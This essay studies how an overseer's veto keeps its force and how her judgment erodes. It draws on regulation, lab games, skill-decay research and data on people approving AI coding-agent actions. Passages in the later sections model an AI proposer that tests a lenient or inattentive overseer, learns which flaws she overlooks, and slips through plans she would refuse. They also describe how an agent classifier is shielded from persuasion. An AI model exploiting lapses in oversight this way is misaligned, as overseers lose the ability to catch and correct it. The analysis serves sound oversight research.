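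Later studies by some of the same researchers reached different conclusions about which decisions deter mergers. Clougherty and Seldeslachts's *The Deterrence Effects of US Merger Policy Instruments*, which used American data for 1986 to 1999, found that firms proposed fewer mergers with direct competitors in industries where the authorities had challenged a larger share of deals. But in *Effective European Antitrust*, Clougherty, Duso and colleagues (2016) found almost the reverse of the 2008 result for the European Commission from 1990 to 2009. Only remedies agreed in the first phase of a review reduced later notifications, and preventing a merger did not. The Commission blocked only about 1.5 mergers a year in the 2008 data, so an effect of blocking would be hard to detect in that data. The merger studies provide stronger evidence that firms watch how an authority treats other firms than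 that firms respond only to an outright rejection.

### One fine and the mills next door

Large American paper mills must report the pollution in their waste water every month, so the regulator usually learns of violations from the mills themselves. Mills are mainly unsure whether the regulator will act. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, counted 423 violations and 24 fines, or about one fine for every 18 violations.

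The study tracked 217 mills under 23 regulatory authorities monthly from 1990 to 1996. Eight of the authorities imposed fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000. The main analysis compares mills whose regulator had fined someone in the past year with mills whose regulator had not. A second comparison tests whether the fined mill improved more than its neighbours.

Shimshack and Ward estimate that one more fine reduced the probability of a violation at mills across the state by about 64 per cent in the following year, with estimates for individual fines ranging from 31 to 75 per cent. Including the fined mill's own extra response raised the average only to 67 per cent, and that extra response was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mills that had paid nothing improved almost as much as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable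 effect on any mill.

In the second year the reduction was only about 27 per cent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills that think the regulator may be changing give more weight to what it did recently, so the effect of an old fine wears off. This resembles the case of the overseer who may have turned lenient without anyone seeing it.

Regulators don't time fines at random. If they tend to fine a mill after an unusually bad spell, violations would probably fall afterwards anyway. Shimshack and Ward point out that fines came on average more than five months after the violation, whereas unusual spells at a mill lasted no more than about three. They also allowed for lasting differences between mills. A change at the regulator itself is harder to rule out. For example, a new director might fine one mill and privately put pressure on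 the rest. The mills would then be responding to the director, and the fine would be the only part of the director's actions recorded in the data. With 24 fines from eight authorities, a few such episodes could greatly affect the results.

The mills also wrote their own reports and might have falsified them to avoid a fine. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing months with and without an inspector on site, and found that after a fine, mills reported about as many violations in both. This check would miss a mill that polluted less during the visit and falsified its reports in other months. That was possible because inspectors had to discuss their plans with management before they began.

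A comparison with no controls shows violation rates 62 per cent lower in years after a fine than in other years, so at least the size of the effect doesn't depend on elaborate statistics.

### Sanctions threats and the next target

A government that threatens economic sanctions, like a president who threatens a veto, must either carry out the threat or drop it if the target refuses to give way. Researchers often assume that dropping the threat damages the government's reputation. Peterson's *Sending a Message* tests this by looking at how the next target behaves.

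Peterson studies sanctions threats by the United States. He compares later targets according to what the United States had recently done to others that resisted, and concludes that imposing sanctions and forgoing them both affect its credibility. The evidence that carrying out a threat helps is suggestive but weaker. Peterson found that a new target was more likely to give in when the United States had recently imposed sanctions on a state that resisted, which supports the direction of the effect but not a particular size.

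Selection makes the enforcement record hard to interpret. Targets that expect sanctions to hurt often change their policy when threatened, so the United States mainly has to decide whether to follow through against the stubborn ones. It also chooses whom to threaten next. After backing down, it might threaten only weak states that it expects to give in, which would make the damage to its reputation look smaller than it was. It might also take on harder cases after imposing sanctions, which would hide some of the benefit to its reputation.

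### The office that stopped returning drafts

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is a closer counterpart to the manager and her weekly plans. It reviews important draft rules before government agencies can issue them. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that OIRA had reviewed between 500 and 700 significant drafts a year since 1994. OIRA can clear a draft with or without changes, encourage the agency to withdraw it, or send it back with a letter. Returning a draft is milder than a veto, and OIRA describes a return as a request for further consideration that does not necessarily imply opposition to the rule.

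The office returned no drafts in the last three years of the Clinton administration, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Regulating the Regulators*. John Graham took over in July 2001, and by March 2002 the office had returned more than 20. OMB's *2002 Report to Congress* says that was more than in all eight Clinton years. The office then returned none between March and September 2002.

If OIRA reviewed drafts at its usual rate, it had been returning about one in twenty. At that pace it would have returned roughly 15 more by September, so either the drafts or the office must have changed, because luck can't explain the lull in returns.

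Agencies could learn from one another's rejections. Graham published his return letters on the internet with the reasons for each, as the Center for Effective Government's *OIRA Transparency Improves as Action Increases* acknowledges, although the group was critical of him. Its *Graham Signals Activist Agenda* describes a June 2002 memo in which he put agencies on notice about his priorities. The lull had begun three months earlier, so the memo cannot have started it.

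OMB said it most often returned drafts because their analysis was inadequate, and it listed openness, promptness and analytic rigour among its goals. Graham's office did not present the returns as a show of toughness. If OMB's account is accurate, the returns were ordinary rejections rather than vetoes meant to build a reputation, though they could still have built one. OMB explained the lull as a sign of improvement.

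It is much less clear whether agencies wrote better drafts as a result. The GAO (2003), the audit office of Congress, examined how OIRA had affected 85 draft rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, OIRA had a significant effect on more than a third of them, but most often it suggested changes to the explanatory text that introduces a rule. These changes were made during review, so they don't show whether agencies had started to anticipate the office's objections. To find that out, someone would have to compare the drafts agencies first submitted before and after the letters went out.

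Without that comparison, several explanations remain possible. Agencies may have improved their analysis. The first returns may have dealt with a batch of weak drafts that Graham inherited. His staff may have begun persuading agencies to withdraw drafts before a letter became necessary. The office may also have become less demanding, though the June memo makes that less likely.

### Playing tough in the laboratory

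Experimenters can avoid the problem of not knowing who is really firm, because they set the players' payoffs themselves.

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game instead of a chain-store game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. Borrowers usually earn more by keeping the money, but there is a small, known probability that a borrower earns more by repaying. A borrower who would prefer to keep the money still has reason to repay early on, so that lenders go on lending. This is the same incentive a lenient overseer has, although the reputation at stake is for honesty rather than toughness. The theory predicts that such borrowers will cheat increasingly often as the last round approaches.

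Camerer and Weigelt found that people behaved roughly as predicted. To fit the data, though, they had to assume that players began with a "homemade prior", a belief that there was about a 17 per cent chance that a borrower would repay even with nothing to gain from it. This was in addition to the probability the experimenters had given them.

In the chain-store example, a prior of 17 per cent would keep out the first six of eight competitors, even if the experimenter included no strong chains.

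In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran an experiment in which a single monopolist faced different entrants over eight periods. Some sessions included strong monopolists, who earned most by fighting. Others had only weak ones, who would have earned more in any single period by giving way. Weak monopolists often fought all entrants in the early periods, whether or not the session included strong ones. Selten's backward reasoning implies that a monopolist known to be weak would never fight.

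People do bluff, as the theory predicts, but the details of their behaviour fit it poorly. Jung and colleagues rejected several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending game and got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. The homemade prior of 17 per cent did not match their data either, so using it to work out how long a manager could keep up a bluff would be a mistake.

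The willingness to fight also depends on the design of the game. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) review attempts to produce predatory pricing, in which an established firm accepts losses to drive out a rival. Isaac and Smith found none in 1985, even under conditions that should have favoured it. Harrison found some in 1988 in a game with several markets. Goeree and Gomez later failed to reproduce his result with the same design, but did so with a simpler one. Bruttel and Glöckner call the design used by Jung and colleagues very stylized, and people may fight most readily when the game makes the logic of fighting obvious.

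Kreps and Wilson's theory treats one returning competitor and a series of different ones alike. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports, however, that long-term opponents in the laboratory challenge the player who is building a reputation significantly more often than one-time opponents do. That player is more predictable than the theory requires, so it is worth finding out how she responds. A long-term opponent keeps the benefit of testing her, most of which a one-time opponent would leave to whoever comes next. On this evidence, the manager should expect more testing proposals from a single AI system than from a succession of different ones, at least if the system weighs future gains as the human players did.

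### How far a fine resembles a veto

A veto stops a plan before it takes effect, whereas a fine for pollution comes after the river is already polluted. The two also differ in what the proposer stands to lose, which matters more to the proposer than the timing.

In the running example, a proposer that proposes 1 to a firm overseer ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had made the safe offer. But if it can submit a corrected plan an hour later, it loses almost nothing by proposing 1 first, and it may do so every week even if it is certain that the overseer will refuse. A mill can't withdraw a violation like this, and a fine leaves it worse off than if it had complied.

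The strong response of the neighbouring mills suggests that proposers can learn from a penalty imposed on someone else, and there is no obvious reason why vetoes should be different. But those mills learned that violations could cost them money. The formal warnings also showed that the regulator objected, yet they had no detectable effect. A veto that only sends a plan back for a quick correction may be more like a warning than a fine. If so, we should expect much less than a 64 per cent improvement.

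Blocked mergers are a better match for vetoes, since the firms lose both the deal and whatever they spent preparing it. Paper mills are a good match in another respect, because they reported their own violations. Most law enforcement deters people partly by making them expect to be caught, but the mills learned from a fine mainly how willing the regulator was to act. A proposer whose overseer sees every plan also wants to know how willing the overseer is to act.

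### Use, disuse and quiet years

These studies measure what happens after an authority uses its power, and none isolates the effect of leaving that power unused. A weaker response after a quiet period could have other causes.

One calculation in the merger study comes close to the case of an unused veto. The European Union's two-year average of blocked mergers fell from 2.5 in 2002 to zero in 2003. Seldeslachts and colleagues estimate from their equation, not from a count of actual notifications, that this fall should have led to 13 per cent more notifications in 2004. The estimate assumes that a fall in blockings encourages firms as much as an equal rise discourages them. The European Union also introduced new competition rules in 2004, which are associated with fewer notifications in the same equation.

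The second-year estimate for the paper mills is more direct, because it describes a regulator that fined someone more than a year ago and has fined nobody since. The apparent drop from 64 to 27 per cent is what we would expect if a reputation fades without use, and it also fits the residual deterrence model. But the estimate combines regulators that had no violations to punish with regulators that left several unpunished. In the reputation models, the first case is like approving a moderate plan and the second is like accepting a testing proposal. Researchers could in principle use the mills' monthly reports to separate the two, although 24 fines would leave very few cases of each.

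An experiment could test the effect of disuse more cleanly, but the eight-round games were not designed to. A player's type stays the same throughout, so in theory a few uneventful rounds give opponents no reason to doubt her. Such an experiment would have to let a firm player turn lenient without her opponents seeing it, and then vary how long they go without provoking her. It would still measure only her willingness to reject, not her ability to recognise a bad choice, because players in these games know from the payoffs what every choice is worth.

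## Losing the skill to judge and reject

Unlike a player in a laboratory game, a manager has to work out for herself what a plan is worth. The second claim about disuse is that she gets worse at this if she never rejects anything.

### The atrophy argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The skill to judge proposals needs practice.
2. An overseer who never rejects a proposal is not practising.
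3. So her skill decays.
4. An overseer who can't recognise a bad proposal can't carry out a threat to reject it, so her threat becomes hollow even if she still has the will.

The second premise is the weakest. The manager practises examining plans, and rejection is only one possible result. If she checks the payment dates against the contracts every Monday and phones someone about each account the plan would close, she practises fifty-two times a year, whether or not she finds anything wrong. Rejecting every tenth plan at random to look strict would give her no practice in judging them.

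A defender of the argument can reply that practice teaches little without feedback. If the manager reads a plan carefully but misses a flaw, approving it feels the same to her as approving a good plan. She may learn of the mistake if an unpaid supplier stops delivering, but other flaws do their damage slowly or in someone else's department. And when her veto works as a threat, the AI system anticipates what she would refuse and leaves it out. The better it does this, the fewer flawed plans she sees and the less practice she gets at rejecting them.

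The reply supports a weaker premise, that an overseer who never sees a flawed proposal, or never hears about the ones she missed, lacks a kind of practice that careful reading doesn't fully replace. How much this matters depends on whether she forgets how to do the analysis, stops concentrating, comes to expect that nothing is wrong, or loses the information and colleagues she used to rely on.

### Skills that go unused

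*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how people lose skills they rarely use. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice while watching, but the unusual situations she has to handle demand more skill than normal running. Bainbridge thought that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. She also suggested that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

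Airline pilots offer a way to test this, because they leave much of their flying to automation and researchers can measure their remaining skill in a simulator. In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This supports the first premise of the atrophy argument. It is weaker evidence that automation erodes skill, because long-haul pilots would land less often even without an autopilot.

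Unlike reading a plan, flying by hand is partly a physical skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested both the physical and mental skills of sixteen airline pilots. Their handling of the controls held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, attentive supervision does count as practice, as critics of the second premise claim. But the study was small, and it couldn't rule out that pilots with better skills simply find it easier to stay involved.

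Office workers can lose analytical skills too. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated one accounting process. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, the accountants could no longer carry out the process. One of them said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The paper describes a loop in which reliance makes workers complacent, so they pay less attention to what the software is doing, check its output less and do less to maintain their own competence. As their skill shrinks, they rely on the software more. This single case shows that the loop can happen, but not how often it does.

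### Attention over a long run

Attention can fail much faster than skill. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge drew on this work when she doubted that anyone could watch a machine effectively for long while almost nothing happened.

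*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments like Mackworth's appears only briefly, whereas a doctor screening X-rays can look at each image until she chooses to move on. Mackworth's result therefore applies more directly to someone watching an AI system write and run code, where a dangerous command may scroll past in seconds, than to a manager with a plan on her desk. The manager can take her time, like the doctor, but is more likely to read the first page properly and skim the rest.

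Rest restores a reviewer's attention, but it doesn't bring back a method she has forgotten. A reviewer may also skim by choice, like the regulator in Dilmé and Garrett's model, which could resume inspections at any time with its competence intact.

### Why people miss what they seldom find

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that volunteers in a 2005 artificial baggage-screening task, run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to the same effect. Targets are even rarer in their work than in the experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence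 effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 per cent.

Signal detection theory, which describes how people decide on uncertain evidence, separates two possible causes. Suppose we can score how suspicious each plan looks to the manager. Sound plans average 0 and flawed plans average 3. Scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some sound plans look worse than some flawed ones. The gap between the two averages is the manager's sensitivity, or how well she can tell flawed plans from sound ones. Her threshold is the score above which she rejects a plan.

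| Manager | Sensitivity | Threshold | Flawed plans she misses | Sound plans she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used to meeting many flawed plans | 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| with a higher threshold | 3 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| with lower sensitivity | 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

These invented figures produce nearly the same miss rates as Wolfe's experiment. A manager who has raised her threshold misses exactly as many flawed plans as one who has lost sensitivity, so misses alone can't show which has happened. But a manager with a higher threshold almost never rejects a sound plan, while one with lower sensitivity rejects sound plans as often as before.

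Raising the threshold isn't always a mistake. If one plan in a hundred is flawed, a threshold of 2.5 is best for a manager who considers a missed flaw about five times as bad as a needless rejection. If she considers them equally bad, the best threshold is about 3, which lets half the flawed plans through. A threshold of 1.5 is best only if she considers a missed flaw 99 times as bad as a needless rejection. She makes a mistake if she drifts up to 2.5 because flaws are rare, when the flaws that do occur could ruin the company.

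Much of the evidence fits a shifted threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the misses, such as forcing people to respond more slowly or having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as we would expect if their threshold had dropped. If they had lost sensitivity, they should not have recovered it in a few minutes.

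The threshold is probably not the whole explanation. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* lists a second possible cause: people who expect to find nothing give up the search too soon. A manager who stops reading a plan at page three has less evidence, so she really is less able to tell a flawed plan from a sound one, but only until she goes back to reading plans to the end. Some misses also come from habit, because people who have pressed the "nothing here" button hundreds of times may press it before they finish looking.

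A year without even a mistaken rejection suggests that the manager's threshold is high, whatever has happened to her sensitivity, unless her plans are much easier to judge than those in the example. With the original threshold of 1.5, she would reject a sound plan by mistake about once every fifteen weeks, and would have only about a 3 per cent chance of approving fifty-two sound plans in a row. With a threshold of 2.5, that chance would be 72 per cent.

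### Losing information and staff

An overseer can keep her skill at judging plans but lose the information she needs to judge them. Suppose a purchasing clerk used to draft a manager's plans and tell her which suppliers were in trouble. When he leaves, the company doesn't replace him because an AI system now drafts the plans. The manager now learns about suppliers mostly from the plans themselves. If a plan omits a supplier's warning, it looks sound to her, and more practice at reading plans would not help her notice the omission.

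Doctors face a version of this problem when AI software writes up their consultations. *Beyond Time Saved* distinguishes accepting a recommendation from accepting a summary. A doctor can question a recommended drug, but a summary may omit or subtly rearrange what the patient said, and later decisions then rest on that summary. In a study of prescribing software that *Beyond Time Saved* cites, clinicians who received wrong automated advice abandoned a correct first judgment in about 5 per cent of cases.

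Institutions can lose advisers as well. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice independent of the executive branch and industry. Members kept all their votes but had fewer advisers of their own to tell them what a technical proposal would do. They closed the office to save money, not because they had stopped rejecting proposals, so the case shows only how an overseer can lose independent advice. Disuse could plausibly cause the same loss, though the effect is hard to measure. A manager who has rejected nothing all year will struggle to justify employing an analyst to find reasons for rejection.

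### Endoscopists with and without AI

The study people cite most often on skill loss from AI is about colonoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors find adenomas unaided once they also work regularly with an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

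Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from roughly the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

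Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate dropped at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The patients and the working conditions had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding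 that AI alone was responsible. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies. That is more than the 22.4 per cent they found unaided in the same months, but less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before the tool existed. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse that the tool only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the fall in the unaided rate has nothing to do with skill.

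Even if AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and they did more than four fifths as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a tool are less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If so, the doctors' attention had changed more than their ability, and it should recover once the tool is permanently removed.

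Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested roughly that in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

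| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the tool was removed. This result and the Polish one could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work in the same months that the doctors were using AI for other patients.

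The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, however. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed, relative to before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have dropped from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The tool had also not helped these doctors, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, so any loss there may have been mainly in smaller or less serious growths, some of which the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

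*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre with AI in half its examination rooms. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with experience over so long a period, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling except the Polish study. Because the Norwegian and single-centre results point the other way, the Polish result looks more like an early warning than an established effect.

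Some doctors also object to the word "deskilling". In a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their effort into others, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities they need when the tool fails or misleads them. This is a reasonable point about medicine, but for an overseer who can only accept or reject, recognising a misleading proposal is the ability that matters, and she has no other part of the job where she could usefully put her effort instead.

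The manager is probably in a worse position than these doctors, because they kept doing their own searching with the tool on or off, whereas she may never have to draft a plan again. None of the colonoscopy studies covers years of only approving.

### When flaws go unseen

A veto threat can fail even when the proposer believes the overseer would use her veto, if it also expects her to miss what she would object to. The AI system may be certain that the manager would refuse any plan that closes accounts without a phone call, and still send her such a plan if it expects her to miss the closure on page nine.

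Suppose the proposer can offer a safe 0.5 or a plan at 1 whose demands are easy to overlook. It expects a veto of the second plan only if the overseer is firm and also spots the problem, so the chance of a veto is her reputation for firmness multiplied by the share of flawed plans she catches. As in the one-round example, the proposer does better by asking for 1 when that chance is below one half. If her reputation is 0.7 and she catches 93 per cent of flawed plans, the chance is 0.65 and the proposer plays safe. If her threshold rises and she catches only 69 per cent, as in the earlier table, the chance falls to 0.48 and the proposer asks for 1, even though she is as likely to be firm as before. Even if everyone knows she is firm, the proposer will ask for 1 once she catches fewer than half of flawed plans.

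The proposer responds to how good it thinks the veto holder is, and she may have got worse without anyone noticing. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found in the accounting firm that skill can erode without either workers or managers acknowledging it. In an earlier paper, the same group (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) called this "latent deskilling", which becomes apparent only when a company discontinues the system. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that people who work with AI assistants lose skill without being aware of it. Good results can also help hide the loss. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection at American veterans' hospitals rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent after an AI tool arrived. An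 accompanying editorial warned that such a tool could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone took the tool away.

An overseer's reputation can therefore outlast her skill. If the AI system still believes that the manager reads and understands every page, it will keep leaving out what she would have refused, and its plans will stay as good as they were. The last step of the atrophy argument overlooks this, because the threat of a veto keeps working until the proposer finds out that she can no longer judge the plans. But the threat deters only deliberate overreach. She loses her protection against honest mistakes as soon as she loses the skill. If the system misreads a contract and schedules a payment for the wrong month, the threat doesn't prevent the error, and she no longer catches it.

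The proposer may well find out before she does. If the system later discovers the misread contract, it will have evidence that she approved a flawed plan, while she will still be unaware of the flaw. From a few such cases, it could learn a good deal about what she overlooks.

Fading skill is more dangerous than fading reputation. A firm overseer restores her reputation by rejecting a proposal sent to test her, but an overseer who has lost the skill to judge approves it without realising it was a test. The proposer then has reason to send more like it, and the overseer cannot see from her record that anything has changed.

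A manager's shifted threshold could in principle correct itself, because flawed plans would stop being rare and she would start to expect them. In the experiments, however, people improved only when they also learned which targets they had missed. A manager who never finds out that she approved flawed plans won't improve this way unless someone arranges the feedback, for instance by planting flawed proposals among the real ones.

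## Human overseers who rarely reject AI proposals

AI coding agents ask for approval so often that a user can match the manager's fifty-two decisions in an afternoon. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. In the setting that was the default until August 2026, it asks before running a command or changing a file. Each of these permission prompts is a small take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent can also propose a plan for a whole task, which the user accepts or rejects before work starts.

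According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. If every prompt had the same chance of approval, about one user in five would approve fifty-two in a row. On the same assumption, almost no one would approve fifty-two plans in a row. The manager reviews plans, but her record looks like that of someone answering permission prompts.

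These rates suggest that people who approve almost every command are still willing to reject the same agent's plans. They don't show that people read plans more carefully than commands. A user may reject a sound plan because she would rather do the job another way. And since most commands are routine, even a user who read every one would approve nearly all of them.

Many users approve commands in advance and so give up the chance to refuse them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

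Counting approvals can also understate how much people oversee AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption works like a late veto, but a count of responses to approval prompts doesn't include it.

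### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many bad commands people let through. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

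The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone might sensibly approve a command in a test environment that she would refuse on her own computer, so 13.6 per cent may be well below what developers catch in real work. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, and it was justifying a change to its product that would stop most of these prompts from appearing.

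Low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end. But Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If the number was not random, the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may have been careless from the start, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

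If the fall is real, it must be mostly due to attention, since testers wouldn't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like. They may have stopped reading the commands, or they may have kept reading but needed more evidence of danger before refusing, as people do when they search for rare targets. We would need to know how often they refused harmless commands to tell which happened, and Anthropic doesn't report that figure.

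### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Public software projects provide a longer record. A proposed code change, called a pull request, normally waits for a reviewer, who can approve it, ask for changes, or comment without deciding. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months of 2025. Together, these reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews.

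Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Many reviewers did not follow this trend. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, 52 per cent of reviewers had become more approving and 28 per cent had become less so.

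Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, meaning that people inspected the code less after many good experiences. They acknowledge that the code may instead have improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code.

The fall in comments does not show that reviewers became less careful. A comment usually points to a problem, so better code would attract fewer comments from an equally careful reviewer. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would have kept inspecting as closely as before, but the number of comments alone can't show whether they did. Better code could also explain why the reviewers whose approvals rose most cut their comments most.

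The timing is better evidence against the rival explanation that updates to the agents caused the rise. If they had, approval should have risen with the date. Yu and colleagues found that it rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, and that the date explained almost nothing more. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because each person's experience grows as the months pass, and half of these reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer. A team may also get better code with experience because it learns what to ask an agent for.

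In January, reviewers on the same projects approved 37.8 per cent of pull requests from human programmers and 30.7 per cent of those from agents. By June, the rate for human programmers had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agents. Reviewers had therefore not become lenient towards all code.

This comparison also makes lost skill an unlikely explanation, because reviewers who could no longer recognise a flaw should have approved more human code as well. Many of the reviewers checked both human and AI code, so unlike the manager, they kept practising.

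Neither study can show whether years of approving proposals do lasting damage. One lasted a single session and the other seven months, and neither retested people after a rest or a period of checking code without AI to see whether they had recovered. The endoscopists have been tested for recovery, with mixed results. For reviewers of AI proposals, the evidence so far is about attention, and in the code-review study even the loss of attention is uncertain.

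### When a second model does the vetoing

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In auto mode, now standard on most of its plans for Claude Code, a second AI model called a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. In October the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the design, explains that the classifier reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its commands.

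The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, or 89 per cent. That is far better than the testers did, but a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the false-alarm rate matters too. The earlier post reports that an older version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. That version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. According to the post, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was checking every action carefully.

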